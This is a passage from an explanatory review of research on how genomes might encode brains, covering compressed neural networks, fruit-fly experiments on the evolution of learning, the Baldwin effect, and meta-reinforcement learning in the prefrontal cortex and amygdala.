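| Small colour photographs | 1,369,738 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

A network with random weights scores 10% on either task. The small network needed 1,973 numbers to reach 94% on digits. At 32 bits each, that is about 63,000 bits, and 1% of the human genome could hold more than 900 encodings of that size. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the machinery that turns the encoding into a network. Even so, the genome clearly has room for many innate skills.

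The compression is less extreme than it sounds, because networks like these contain a lot of redundancy. Shuvaev and colleagues note that engineers can often delete 90% of a network's weights with minimal loss of accuracy. A network that had memorised many unrelated facts would be harder to compress. A factor of 1,000 is also far short of the brain's 600,000. The method could in principle achieve that much compression, since the length of the labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, and 37 binary digits would be enough to label each neuron in a human brain. But even if the method can assign a strength to every connection, those strengths may not work well.

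In each of 500 rounds, the program trained the large network briefly on the task, then fitted the small network to the resulting weights. The small network's output became the large network's starting point for the next round. Both the training and the fitting used gradient descent. What the large network learned thus passed straight into the "genome", as if a blacksmith's children inherited their parent's strong arms. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of inheritance is biologically unrealistic. They have shown that a compact encoding of these skills exists, but not that natural selection could find one using only differences in survival and reproduction.

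### Whether compression helps with new tasks

If a bottleneck favours general rules, a compressed network should learn related tasks faster than one that starts from random weights. But a network generated for digits learned to classify pictures of clothing slightly more slowly, apparently because it had to unlearn digits first. *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (Frank, 2026) describes the same risk for natural selection, whose solutions may fit past challenges too closely and fail when the environment changes.

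The results were better when the original task was harder. Shuvaev and colleagues took a network compressed on the colour photographs and trained it to read house numbers in street images. Training took about 20 passes through the data when it started from random weights, and about one when it started from a copy of all the uncompressed photograph network's weights. The generated weights did as well as the copied ones, although the small network that produced them had 92 times fewer parameters.

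When the experimenters transferred only the first layer, the network with compressed weights reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the network with directly copied weights. The first layer picks up simple visual features, which are useful for many kinds of image. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights, because those layers were specific to the photographs. Compression seems to help when the original task contains something general to extract.

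In tests on a simulated running animal, the learning program without compression often found odd ways of moving forward, such as tumbling on the animal's head or sliding on its back. Networks generated at 4.9-fold compression made the animal run normally. When the experimenters raised gravity by 50%, the compressed network did badly at first but improved within several hundred attempts, while a direct copy of the uncompressed network adapted much more slowly. These comparisons come from a handful of training runs on one simulated body, at a compression far milder than a genome's.

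However, the compressed networks did not learn the original task faster. On the colour photographs, they started with higher accuracy and then improved along the same curve as a network that had reached that accuracy by ordinary training, so the outer loop had supplied knowledge without changing the inner loop's speed.

### Compressing the learning rule

Wang and colleagues tried the reverse. Their outer loop passes on rules for changing connections, and most of the connections start each life at random. The rules build on an old idea in neuroscience, that a connection changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins:

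change in strength = m × (A·x·y + B·x + C·y + D)

Here x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron, and m is a signal that turns learning up or down across a whole layer. The outer loop sets A, B, C and D. If every connection has its own four values, the learning rule takes up more space than the connections. Joining each of 64 neurons to each of 64 others makes 4,096 connections, and the learning rule then requires 16,384 values.

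Wang and colleagues instead assigned the values to neurons. A connection's A is the product of one number from the sending neuron and one from the receiving neuron, and B, C and D are calculated the same way. This reduces the 16,384 values to 512. The saving grows with the network, because the number of values rises in proportion to the number of neurons, while the number of possible connections rises with the square of that number.

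Simulated evolution tuned these numbers over at least 15,000 generations. Each agent had eight attempts at an unfamiliar maze and could see only the squares immediately around it. The experimenters tested the evolved agents on 2,048 new mazes of each size. In the larger mazes, agents with 1,347 inherited numbers beat fixed-weight LSTMs with more than 20,000. The LSTMs started well but stopped improving by about the third attempt, whereas the agents with changing connections began with little ability and kept improving. In the smallest mazes, the LSTMs were slightly ahead.

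The small inherited rule may not be the only reason its agents did well. They had 5,120 quantities that could change during life, far more than the LSTMs had, and Wang and colleagues think this extra room for memory also mattered. A smaller rule is not always better, since performance dropped clearly when they cut the inherited numbers to 707.

Together, the two projects show why the bottleneck argument cannot settle the disagreement between Zador and the opposing view. A small set of inherited numbers can produce a network that reads digits before it has seen one, or a network that starts with almost no knowledge of its task and learns well. The genome is too small to list every connection, but that limit is compatible with either kind of network.

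### The genome as a generative model

In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) criticize the familiar metaphors of the genome as a blueprint or a computer program for an animal. The parts of a blueprint match the parts of the building, but no stretch of DNA matches a particular limb or brain region. The program metaphor suggests explicit instructions carried out in order, whereas genes affect one another in large networks, with much random noise.

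They propose instead that the genome is a generative model, a compact description from which a process can produce new examples of a type. They draw an analogy with a variational autoencoder, a neural network made up of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses images, of horses for example, into a small set of numbers called latent variables. The decoder turns such numbers back into an image, and can produce horses that were not in the training data. In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, the DNA sequence holds the latent variables, and the development of the embryo is the decoder.

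The comparison helps explain why most traits depend on many genes and most genes affect many traits, yet breeders can often change one trait without altering the average of the others. In autoencoders trained on faces, each latent variable can likewise affect many features, but adjusting some combinations of variables changes a person's apparent age without changing the rest of the face.

The analogy has limits, some of which Mitchell and Cheney set out. An autoencoder has a fixed decoder, while an embryo builds its own as it grows, starting from proteins already in the egg. The embryo also relies heavily on physics, so the genome only has to steer how proteins fold and how cells stick together, not describe these processes. The analogy also leaves open how much a newborn knows, because a model of how to build an animal is not a model of the world the animal will live in.

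A genome only has to describe a range of brains that work, whereas the 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits behind the 600,000-fold gap describe one particular brain, with every accident of its growth. The genome needs no information about connections that can be left to chance without harm.

### Random wiring and newer models

Lachi and colleagues built this kind of chance into a simulated genome. They sorted neurons into cell types and stored only the average and spread of connection strengths for each pair of types. Each individual drew its connections at random from those distributions. At high compression, these networks classified digits and photographs more accurately before training than networks from the fixed method of Shuvaev and colleagues. At low compression, the fixed method did better, partly because the random version always had to keep some spread.

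The random version also produced varied individuals. Lachi and colleagues generated 100 controllers for a four-legged walker from a single genome and found large differences in how well they moved, with both normal and longer legs. In an unpredictable environment, such variety makes it more likely that at least some individuals will do well. But the randomness also reduced performance. Even with no compression, the walkers got only about 75% of the reward of an ordinary trained agent, and agents on the running task got about 45%.

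Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, used a small network to generate only the links between the modules of a larger one. The larger network had to keep track of a stream of ones and zeros, and it gained another copy of the same module each time the task required a longer memory. With 80 neurons per module, training the links directly adds 6,400 weights for every new module. The small network stayed almost the same size however many modules there were, and the larger network solved equally difficult tasks whether its links were generated or trained directly.

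In networks with fewer than 60 neurons per module, the generated links were also more robust to random noise added to them. Hamidi and colleagues trained their small network directly on task errors, whereas Shuvaev and colleagues fitted theirs to weights that had already learned the task. Training on task errors avoids the most obviously unrealistic kind of inheritance, but it still uses gradient descent in place of natural selection.

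## When natural selection favours learning over fixed behaviour

A small genome can hold either fixed behaviour or a good way of learning, so we can't predict from its size which will evolve. That depends on how each affects survival and reproduction. The behavioural ecologist David Stephens argued in 1991 that learning evolves where the best behaviour changes from one generation to the next but stays fairly steady within a lifetime. If the best behaviour never changed, animals could inherit it without having to learn, whereas if it changed every hour, anything they learned would be out of date before they could use it.

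Learning is one form of phenotypic plasticity, the capacity of one genotype to produce different traits in response to cues. Water fleas, for example, grow a helmet and a tail spine when they detect chemicals that predators release. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, summarise the theory of when flexibility evolves, drawing on work by Stephens, Stephen Stearns and Thomas DeWitt. Selection tends to favour flexibility when conditions fluctuate and reliable cues reveal the current ones, and tends to work against it when conditions are stable, cues are unreliable or the drawbacks of flexibility are too great.

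In *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, Kawecki points out an important difference between learning and the water flea's response. Past selection tied the flea's helmet to a particular chemical, but a bird can learn to press a lever for food even though none of its ancestors encountered one.

### A minimal model

Suppose that a fixed, inherited behaviour is right with probability p. A learner is right with probability r but pays a cost c, measured on a scale where being right is worth 1. Learning wins when:

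r − c > p

With r = 0.95 and c = 0.1, the learner scores 0.85. It beats a fixed behaviour that is right 60% of the time and loses to one that is right 90% of the time.

The more the best behaviour varies between generations, the lower p is. Misleading cues and change within a lifetime both lower r. If r falls to 0.8, the learner scores 0.7 and loses to a fixed behaviour with p = 0.75, which it would have beaten before. Against a fixed behaviour with p = 0.9, it would lose even without the 0.1 deducted for learning.

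The cost c includes the time and energy that learning takes and the mistakes an animal makes before it has learned. Zador illustrates the effect of these mistakes with two imaginary species that perform equally well as adults. One has 98% of its adult performance at birth, while the other starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. The first species outcompetes the second because more of its young survive that month and it can breed sooner.

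The result can change if learning leads to better adult performance. Suppose the fixed species stays at 98% for life, while the learner improves steadily from 50% to 100% over its first month. The learner then needs to live 12.5 months for its total performance to catch up. If the fixed species stayed at 80% instead, the learner would need only five or six weeks. This calculation shows why lifespan matters, though it ignores deaths from early mistakes, which would make learning less advantageous.

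### Lifespan and the time it takes to learn

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, studied this effect with an agent that chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. The safe machine always pays 0. The risky machine's average payout, μ, stays the same throughout a life but differs between lives, following a bell curve centred on −1. Individual payouts also scatter around μ. An agent that tries the risky machine n times in a life of T choices, then sticks with whichever machine looks better, can expect to earn:

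−n + (T − n) × average of (μ if the agent's estimate of μ is above 0, otherwise 0)

The first term is the price of finding out, and the second is what the agent earns from knowing.

If each machine's payout is constant within a life, a single try reveals μ. When μ has a standard deviation of 1 across lives, the risky machine is better in 16% of lives, and learning is worthwhile if a life has at least 14 choices. When the standard deviation is 0.5, the risky machine is better in only 2% of lives, and learning is worthwhile only if a life has at least 237 choices.

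When payouts are noisy, learning can lose more than it gains, even if the knowledge would be valuable. Suppose that, in the case where μ has a standard deviation of 1, individual payouts scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10. An agent with 100 choices that spends 20 of them on the risky machine loses 20 on average and earns back less than 0.1, because 20 payouts this noisy are too few to estimate μ well. Its best policy is never to try the machine. Lange and Sprekeler conclude that hard-coded behaviour suits problems that would take too long to learn, as well as those with the same answer in every life.

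They then used reinforcement learning to train LSTM networks on many such lives, with different settings for the uncertainty, the scatter and the lifespan. After training, the weights stayed fixed, so the networks could learn only through changes in their activations. The networks behaved as the theory predicted, with some exploring and others always choosing the safe machine.

Near the boundary between settings that favour learning and those that favour fixed behaviour, the outcome depended on chance. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks, each from a different random start, on settings where learning was slightly better. Some learned to explore, while others never chose the risky machine. Both strategies were local optima, meaning that small changes to either made it worse, so a network that had reached one tended to stay there. An evolving population could presumably get stuck in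 the same way, although the outer loop here was gradient descent.

In a second test, agents searched a six-by-six grid for three rewards. The smallest was in the same place in every life, the medium one could be in any of 5 places, and the largest in any of 11. Agents trained for short lives walked straight to the small reward again and again. Those trained for longer lives searched for the medium one, and those trained for the longest lives searched for the largest. Some switched to the small reward near the end of life, when there was no time left to reach a better one. Agents did worse when their test lifespan differed from the one they had trained for, so the outer loop had produced a way of learning suited to a particular lifespan.

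### Breeding flies that learn better

Biologists broadly agree that the predictability and timescale of change affect whether selection favours learning, according to *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019). Testing this by comparing species is difficult because it requires assumptions about evolutionary pasts that nobody can observe. Fruit flies allow a more direct test because a generation takes about two weeks and experimenters can control the conditions each generation faces.

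Frédéric Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki ran the best-known experiment of this kind, which Mery (2003) describes in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*. They kept eight selected and eight control populations, each with 150 adults per generation. The flies could lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly. For the first three hours, one of the jellies offered to the selected populations contained quinine, which flies can taste but not smell. The experimenters then replaced both jellies with clean ones. They bred the next generation from eggs laid between the sixth and ninth hours on the flavour that had not been bitter.

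The bitter fruit alternated between generations, so a strong inherited preference was a disadvantage. Flies that always laid 90% of their eggs on orange would place 90% correctly in one generation and 10% in the next. Growth multiplies across generations, so the relevant average is the geometric mean, which is 30% in this case. Flies with no preference would average 50%, and flies that learned well enough to lay 60% of their eggs on the right fruit in every generation would average 60%.

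At the start, the bitter taste had no detectable effect on where flies later laid their eggs. From about generation 15, the selected flies consistently avoided the fruit that had been bitter. By generation 23, Mery estimated that better learning gave them a 15% advantage over control flies under these conditions. The selected flies' untrained preference between orange and pineapple had not changed.

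The selected flies learned faster and remembered longer. They responded after 45 minutes of training, whereas control flies needed 135 minutes to learn to avoid pineapple and 225 to avoid orange. With enough training, the control flies did equally well, but they showed no detectable memory of the training two hours later, while the selected flies still remembered it after three.

The selected flies also learned better than control flies on new problems, such as choosing between apple and tomato. Kawecki reports that they were also better at learning to link a smell to violent shaking, a task that used a different punishment and did not involve laying eggs. Selection on one narrow task had improved a fairly general ability to learn from unpleasant experiences.

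These results confirm that flies differ in inherited learning ability and that selection can act on those differences when learning helps only indirectly, through the number of offspring. But selection may not work for every task. Kawecki mentions a later, unsuccessful attempt to breed flies that were better at avoiding a smell linked to shaking.

### What better learning costs

Flies can evolve better learning quickly, yet wild flies haven't done so, most likely because it has drawbacks. Mery and Kawecki raised larvae from the selected and control populations in separate vials. They added larvae of a white-eyed strain to every vial, with too little food for all to survive. Control flies made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, but selected flies made up only about 55% in theirs. Crosses between populations ruled out inbreeding as the explanation. A loss of that size could easily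 outweigh a 15% advantage in choosing where to lay eggs, at least where food is scarce.

The selected flies also aged faster. Females lived 15% less long and males 10% less long than controls of the same sex. Flies in the wild rarely live long enough to grow old, so Kawecki considers the weaker larvae more important. Both trade-offs also appeared in reverse, as populations bred for slower ageing and populations bred to grow on very poor food both learned poorly.

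These drawbacks affect flies whether or not they ever use their ability to learn. Mery found that using it has a drawback too, since flies given a learning task every day laid fewer eggs than flies kept in similar conditions with nothing to learn. But young selected flies laid as many eggs as control flies in good conditions, and they developed just as quickly. Experiments also found no trade-off between learning and resistance to parasites.

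### Which experiences are worth learning from

Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens tested the theory's main variables separately. In the first of two experiments described in Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, they varied how reliably experience predicted the best action (roughly r in the minimal model) and how far the best action stayed fixed over the generations (roughly p). After 30 generations, the combination of the two determined whether flies evolved to learn or not to learn. Change alone was therefore not enough to favour learning, because experience also had to predict the best action reliably.

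The second experiment varied the reliability of smells and colours independently. After 40 generations, flies from environments with reliable smells learned better about smells than about colours, and flies from environments with reliable colours showed the opposite pattern. So selection can shape both what an animal learns easily and how well it learns overall. Mery and Kawecki's flies improved more broadly, perhaps because nothing in their environment rewarded them for ignoring other kinds of cue.

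Something similar may explain why rats readily link a stomach upset to a taste but not to an earlier light or sound. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* treats this as an adaptation, since in nature a taste is much more likely to be connected with illness than a light or sound is. In machine-learning terms, the rat has an inductive bias about the causes of illness.

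### How learning can guide evolution

Once animals can learn, their learning affects which genes spread. In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan published a small simulation of the Baldwin effect that shows how learning could help evolution solve a problem that would otherwise be difficult.

1. Each individual has 20 connections, and only one combination of settings is any use. There are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. A nearly correct combination is no better than a hopeless one, so without learning, selection has no way to tell when it is getting close.
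2. Each connection has a gene that sets it to "on", sets it to "off" or leaves it open. In the first generation of 1,000 individuals, half the genes are open and the rest are evenly split between on and off.
3. During its life, an individual makes up to 1,000 random guesses at its open settings. It stops if it finds the right combination. A single wrong inherited setting makes success impossible.
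4. Its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to 1 + 19n/1,000, where n is the number of guesses left over. Offspring mix the genes of two parents and inherit none of what their parents learned.

At the start, each gene has a 25% chance of being wrong, so only about 3 individuals in 1,000 have no wrong settings (0.75²⁰ is about 0.3%). If one of them has ten open settings, it faces 1,024 combinations and has a 62% chance of finding the right one. An individual with five open settings needs about 32 guesses on average and has a fitness above 19, compared with 1 for those that never succeed. Individuals with more correct settings find the answer sooner, so learning turns a single fitness peak into a slope. In the simulation, wrong settings soon disappeared and correct ones became more common.

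The problem suits the argument unusually well because the right answer never changes and an individual knows at once when it has found it. Mery notes that in models with more general assumptions, learning speeds up evolution only under highly restricted conditions. Learning can also slow evolution down by letting animals with poor inherited behaviour do almost as well as the rest.

Mery and Kawecki observed both effects in flies. They bred some populations only from eggs laid on orange and others only from eggs laid on pineapple, with the same fruit every generation. In half of the populations, the flies first encountered the other fruit laced with quinine, so they could learn which to prefer. The opportunity to learn led to a weaker innate preference for orange in populations selected for orange, but a stronger innate preference for pineapple in those selected for pineapple.

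Kawecki suggests that the difference came from the flies' initial preference. They already laid about 57% of their eggs on orange when they had a choice, so learning may have helped flies with a weaker preference for orange catch up. If learning raised one fly's share of eggs on orange from 60% to 80% and another's from 70% to 84%, the second fly's relative advantage would shrink from 17% to 5%, and selection would favour it less strongly.

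The flies' initial preference for pineapple was only about 40%, and a fly that strongly prefers the wrong fruit may rarely try the right one. If learning raised one such fly's preference for pineapple from 20% to 22% and another's from 30% to 42%, the second fly's advantage would grow from 50% to 91%. More generally, according to a mathematical result that Kawecki cites, learning speeds up evolution when it brings a proportionally larger gain to individuals that are already genetically fitter. He presents his account of the flies as a hypothesis, and other explanations remain possible.

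Learning ability also improved in these unchanging environments. The theory can accommodate this apparent exception because p in the minimal model is how often the current inherited behaviour is right, not how often a perfect one would be. While the flies still laid around half their eggs in the wrong place, selection could favour learning, even though a strong innate preference would eventually have guided egg-laying more efficiently.

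### Genetic assimilation

Sometimes a trait that first appeared in response to a cue becomes inherited and appears without the cue. Conrad Waddington, who named this process genetic assimilation, demonstrated it in 1953. As Ku and colleagues recount, he exposed fruit-fly pupae to heat, which made some of them develop wings without a particular cross-vein. He bred only from those flies, generation after generation, and eventually produced flies that lacked the vein even when they had not been heated.

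The heat did not need to change any genes for this to happen. In a simple model, many genes each add a little to a fly's score, and the vein disappears when the score exceeds 3. Scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so only about one fly in 740 lacks the vein. If heat adds 2.5 to every score, 31% of flies lack it, and the experimenter can identify the flies that were closest to the threshold. Breeding from those flies gradually raises the average score. Once it has risen by 3, half the flies lack the vein without heat.

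Waddington's experiment involved no learning, and he chose the parents himself. It shows that assimilation can happen, but is little evidence of how often natural selection turns learned behaviour into instinct. Hinton and Nowlan's simulation suggests that the process may stall, since open settings were still common after 50 generations. Selection weakens because learning becomes almost as good as instinct. Closing one of five open settings saves an average of 16 guesses and raises fitness by about 1.6%. Closing the last one saves a single guess and raises fitness by about 0.1%, which chance can easily outweigh in a population of 1,000.

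Assimilation should go further when learning is slow, dangerous or resource-intensive, but only if the necessary genetic variation exists and conditions stay the same for long enough. The genome can also hold only so much information and, as Byrnes argues, has limited ways to access concepts that each brain learns in its own way. Ku and colleagues found a similar trade-off between flexible and fixed solutions in transformers.

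Many behaviours also have one part that stays the same across generations and another that changes. In Zador's example, a fruit-eating animal could evolve an innate tendency to look for trees, because fruit grows on trees in every generation, but each individual would still have to learn where the trees are.

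## Meta-reinforcement learning in the prefrontal cortex

Evolution is not the only slow process that can produce a fast learner. Practice also made Harlow's monkeys faster learners, so something in their brains must have acted as an outer loop within a single life. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, proposed a mechanism. Dopamine slowly changes the connections of the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, until its activity alone can carry out a second, faster kind of reward learning. They call the effect meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL. (The lead author is Jane Wang of the AI company DeepMind, not the Wang whose group evolved maze-learning agents.)

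### Three premises

In the standard account of reward learning, bursts of dopamine encode a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. This signal changes connections in the striatum, a region below the cortex, so that the animal is more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected.

Two findings fit this account badly. Prefrontal neurons keep track of recent actions, recent rewards and the value of each option, which looks like a complete reward-learning system of its own. Dopamine signals also reflect knowledge of how a task works, which an animal could not get just by linking actions to rewards. To explain both, Wang and colleagues combine three premises, each of which already had support:

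1. The prefrontal cortex, together with the parts of the striatum and thalamus it connects to, is a recurrent network. Its activity at one moment feeds into its activity at the next, so it can carry information forward in time. Its inputs include the animal's latest action and the reward that followed.
2. Dopamine slowly adjusts the connections in this network, much as in the standard account.
3. The animal faces a stream of related tasks instead of a single one.

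The connections change too slowly to solve any one task. But over many tasks, the network earns more reward if its activity keeps track of what has worked in the current one, so dopamine strengthens connections that allow this tracking. A fast learning procedure can develop this way even if no part of the brain is built specifically for it.

### The two-armed bandit

Wang and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a two-armed bandit, a task that involves choosing repeatedly between two slot machines, or arms. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, standing in for dopamine, adjusted the weights of an LSTM network over many episodes, each with new payout probabilities for the arms. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on new bandits.

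With its weights frozen, the network tried both arms and gradually settled on the better one. This took longer when the arms gave rewards 60% and 40% of the time than when they gave them 75% and 25% of the time. The network lost about as little reward to wrong choices as standard algorithms that engineers designed for such problems. It stored what it learned about each new pair of arms in its activity, as a transformer does when it learns in context.

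Another version of the network trained on bandits whose two payout chances always added up to 100%. On the same 75/25 problem, it found the better arm faster. Linked arms can speed up learning because a win on one arm is also evidence against the other. Suppose that every payout chance is equally likely at first, so the estimate for each arm is 50%. One win on the left raises the left estimate to 67%. If the arms are independent, the right estimate stays at 50%. If the chances must add up to 100%, the right estimate falls to 33%, which doubles the gap between the arms. The network learned the inductive bias that the chances add up to 100% from its task distribution, and this bias would mislead it on bandits with unrelated arms.

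### A learning rate that adapts

The simplest model of reward learning updates an estimate like this:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate. If the old estimate is 0.5 and a reward of 1 arrives, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate to 0.55, and a rate of 0.5 moves it to 0.75. The best rate is higher in a volatile environment, where the better option keeps changing, than in a stable one, where a surprising result is probably chance.

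In an earlier experiment, people used higher learning rates in volatile periods than in stable ones. Wang and colleagues gave their network the same kind of task, in which the payout chances stayed the same for 100 trials and swapped every 25 trials for another 100. With its weights frozen, the network also learned faster in the volatile periods, and 37% of its units tracked the volatility.

The network's learning rates within the task were orders of magnitude higher than 0.00005, the learning rate of the algorithm that trained it. The exact ratio means little, because one rate scales changes in an estimate and the other scales changes in weights. Trial counts give a clearer comparison. Training took 8 million trials (40,000 episodes of 200 trials) and produced a network that could follow swaps 25 trials apart.

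### Dopamine signals that reflect inference

Another simulation deals with a puzzling result from monkeys. One of two targets on a screen gave juice and the other gave nothing, and they occasionally swapped roles without warning. As soon as a monkey discovered that one target had changed, its dopamine neurons also responded differently to the other, although the monkey had not yet seen what that target now gave. In the standard account, a target's value should change only through experience with that target.

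Suppose the left target has just stopped giving juice, and either target may appear next. Before one appears, the monkey expects juice with probability 0.5. When the right target appears, a monkey that understands the swap raises its expectation to 1, so the prediction error is +0.5. If the monkey relies only on what the right target gave before, its expectation falls to 0, and the error is −0.5.

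The simulated network behaved like the monkey that understands the swap. The recurrent network supplied the expected reward in the prediction error, and its activity had come to represent which target was currently rewarded. Slow training by prediction errors had therefore produced a network that improved the reward estimates used to compute those errors. The match with real dopamine neurons was imperfect, since they responded less strongly to an inferred change than to an experienced one. Recordings from a related brain region, the lateral habenula, were closer to the simulation.

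### Evolution as a third loop

In this theory, both loops run within one lifetime. In the outer loop, dopamine drives changes in the network's connections over many tasks, while in the inner loop, the network's activity changes within a task. Evolution would be a third loop around these two, which shaped the layout of the network, the effects of dopamine and what the animal finds rewarding. Whether AI training corresponds to evolution or to dopamine-driven learning within a lifetime is therefore a separate question.

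The simulations have no evolutionary loop, which may help explain why they need so much training. Wang and colleagues built a version of Harlow's task in which a network chose between pictures on a simulated screen. Only 14 of the 50 networks matched the monkeys' one-trial learning, and they did so after about 100,000 episodes in each of 32 parallel streams of training, whereas the monkeys needed only a few hundred problems. The networks needed more training partly because they also had to learn to see and to keep the screen in view, which the monkeys could already do. The simulation shows that reward can train such a learner, but not that it can do so within an animal's lifetime.

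Another weakness is that the networks learned by backpropagation, which calculates a separate correction for every weight. Real neurons probably don't use backpropagation in that form. *Biologically plausible gated recurrent neural networks for working memory and learning-to-learn* explores similar networks with a learning rule meant to be more realistic.

### Blocking plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex

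The theory predicts that blocking synaptic plasticity will impair an animal that is still learning how to learn, but not one that is already an expert. In 2023, a team at the University of California San Diego tested this in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes. Mice licked left or right for water. One side was more likely to provide it, and the chances changed every 60 to 80 trials. Over many daily sessions, the mice got better at using recent rewards to choose a side.

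The researchers gave some mice a light-activated protein that blocks CaMKII, an enzyme that connections between neurons need for lasting strengthening. They switched on the light for three seconds after every choice, in all 30 training sessions. The five mice with the protein did about as well as five control mice for the first five days, but then improved more slowly. Another five mice trained without the light until they were experts. Blocking the enzyme in every other session then had no detectable effect on how they adjusted their choices from trial to trial.

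Expert mice still relied on activity in the same region. When the researchers silenced it on about 13% of trials in six mice, the choices on those trials largely stopped depending on past rewards. This supports the idea that plasticity creates a fast learning process that then runs through neural activity.

The groups were small, so a modest effect on the experts could have gone unnoticed. The protein also leaves some forms of plasticity intact. For example, short-lived changes in how much neurotransmitter a neuron releases could store a few recent rewards. Plasticity in other regions could have contributed too.

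On the trial after a silenced one, the mice largely went back to using past rewards. This doesn't fit easily with the simplest version of the theory, in which the record of recent rewards exists only in the activity of the orbitofrontal cortex, because silencing should then have erased it. Another region, or a short-lived change in connections, probably also stored the record.

### Faster learning that fades within a day

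In *Emergence of rapid value inference through meta-reinforcement learning*, Lee, Hennig and colleagues (2026) found a similar division of labour outside the prefrontal cortex. They studied the basolateral amygdala, part of a brain region that helps animals learn what is rewarding or dangerous. Mice smelled one of two odours, only one of which predicted water, and the researchers measured how much the mice licked before any water arrived.

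In the stable task, the same odour always predicted water. In the dynamic task, the odours swapped roles halfway through each session of 200 trials. Each session began with the roles from the end of the previous one, so remembering them helped the mice. The table compares mice in the stable task, or at their first reversal, with mice that had at least 12 days of practice at reversals.

| Measure | Stable task or first reversal | Dynamic task, after practice |
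|---|---|---|
| Time constant for learning that an odour predicts water | 80.5 trials | 2.4 trials |
| Time constant for learning that an odour no longer predicts water | 52.3 trials | 8.1 trials |
| Memory of which odour predicts water | Nearly intact after 8 days | At chance after 1 day |
| Effect of blocking plasticity in the amygdala | Worse learning on the first day | None detected |
| Effect of silencing the amygdala during the odour | Worse performance | Worse performance |
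| Effect of silencing the amygdala between trials | None detected | Worse performance |

A time constant is the number of trials it takes to cover about 63% of the distance to the final level. The fall from 80.5 to 2.4 trials is partly due to the mice in the slower case meeting the odours for the first time. The fall from 52.3 to 8.1 trials is a fairer comparison because both figures come from mice unlearning an odour they already knew, and it is still more than a sixfold gain in speed.

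This speed came with poor memory in the practised mice. After a day's break, they licked for both odours. Even a five-minute pause within a session reduced their memory to chance. Lee and colleagues describe a trade-off in which values held in neural activity can change within a few trials but fade, while values stored in the connections between neurons change slowly and last.

Fading activity could explain the forgetting, but so could an expectation of reversals. A mouse that has learned that the roles reverse has good reason to be less certain of them after a long gap, even if it remembers the last ones perfectly. The roles never changed during a break in this task, but the mice may not have known that.

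#### Did the learning move elsewhere?

To block plasticity, Lee and colleagues injected a drug that inhibits CaMKII, the same enzyme as in the San Diego experiment. On the first day of the stable task, the eight mice that received it told the odours apart less well than 11 mice injected with salt water. In seven mice that were already practised at reversals, the drug made no detectable difference.

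Lee and colleagues tested whether the learning had moved to another region, whose connections were now changing instead. If it had, they reasoned, the amygdala should no longer be needed. But when they silenced it with light during the odour in five mice, performance fell in both tasks. This does not fully rule out a move, because the amygdala could still be passing on values learned elsewhere.

Silencing the amygdala between trials was more informative, because it affected only the dynamic task. In recordings, the activity of some amygdala neurons between trials also depended on which roles currently applied, and it predicted how much a mouse would lick at the next odour. The amygdala therefore seems to help hold the current rule in its activity, although it may receive that information from the hippocampus or the orbitofrontal cortex.

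#### Simulating plasticity that never stops

Wang and colleagues froze their networks' weights for testing, but an animal's connections can keep changing. Lee and colleagues therefore simulated networks that updated their weights at every step. In the dynamic task, these networks learned each reversal slowly at first and then abruptly became much faster. Stopping all weight changes prevented learning in the stable task, but practised networks could still learn in the dynamic task.

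The switch to fast learning depended on how many past time steps the weight updates covered. Networks whose updates covered only the last 90 steps did not make the switch, while those whose updates covered 360 did. Lee and colleagues suggest that different brain areas may follow the same learning rule over different spans of time, which would make some areas better suited to meta-RL than others.

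#### Learning about an odour without smelling it

After a reversal, Lee and colleagues presented only one of the odours for up to 20 trials and then tested the other. Mice with practice at reversals had already changed their response to the withheld odour, but mice going through their first reversal had not. Dopamine signals showed the same pattern, as they had in the monkeys.

Other mice trained with odours that gained and lost their value together. When one odour stopped predicting water, these mice also expected less from the other. Mice trained with unrelated odours showed little sign of this inference. Like the network trained on bandits with linked arms, the mice had learned how their options were related and used this to learn more from each result.

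### Recordings in rats and brain scans in people

In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) followed activity in the medial prefrontal cortex of four rats learning a new rule about rewards. The rats moved among three patches, each with two feeding ports. While a rat stayed in one patch, each return to a port cut the chance of food there by 80%. Moving to a different patch restored that chance.

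The researchers used the activity to estimate how attractive it was for a rat to leave its current patch. Early in learning, a reward lowered this value, as expected of an animal that repeats what has just worked. Later, the value rose even after a reward, because the patch was about to run low. In three of the four rats, the value also dropped sharply as the rat entered a new patch, before it found out whether there was food.

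On average, individual neurons encoded value about as strongly late in learning as early on, but the dynamics of the whole population's activity changed, as the theory would predict. Sun and colleagues did not manipulate or measure plasticity, so their results cannot show what caused the change.

*The geometry of context-dependent biased decisions during learning* (2026) reports that as subjects learned to adjust to a new reward context after a single trial, their prefrontal activity switched between contexts faster. Recurrent networks trained on the same task reproduced this pattern. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues) extends the meta-RL model to networks that learn which mental operation to perform next. The extended model reproduces activity patterns from the macaque orbitofrontal cortex.

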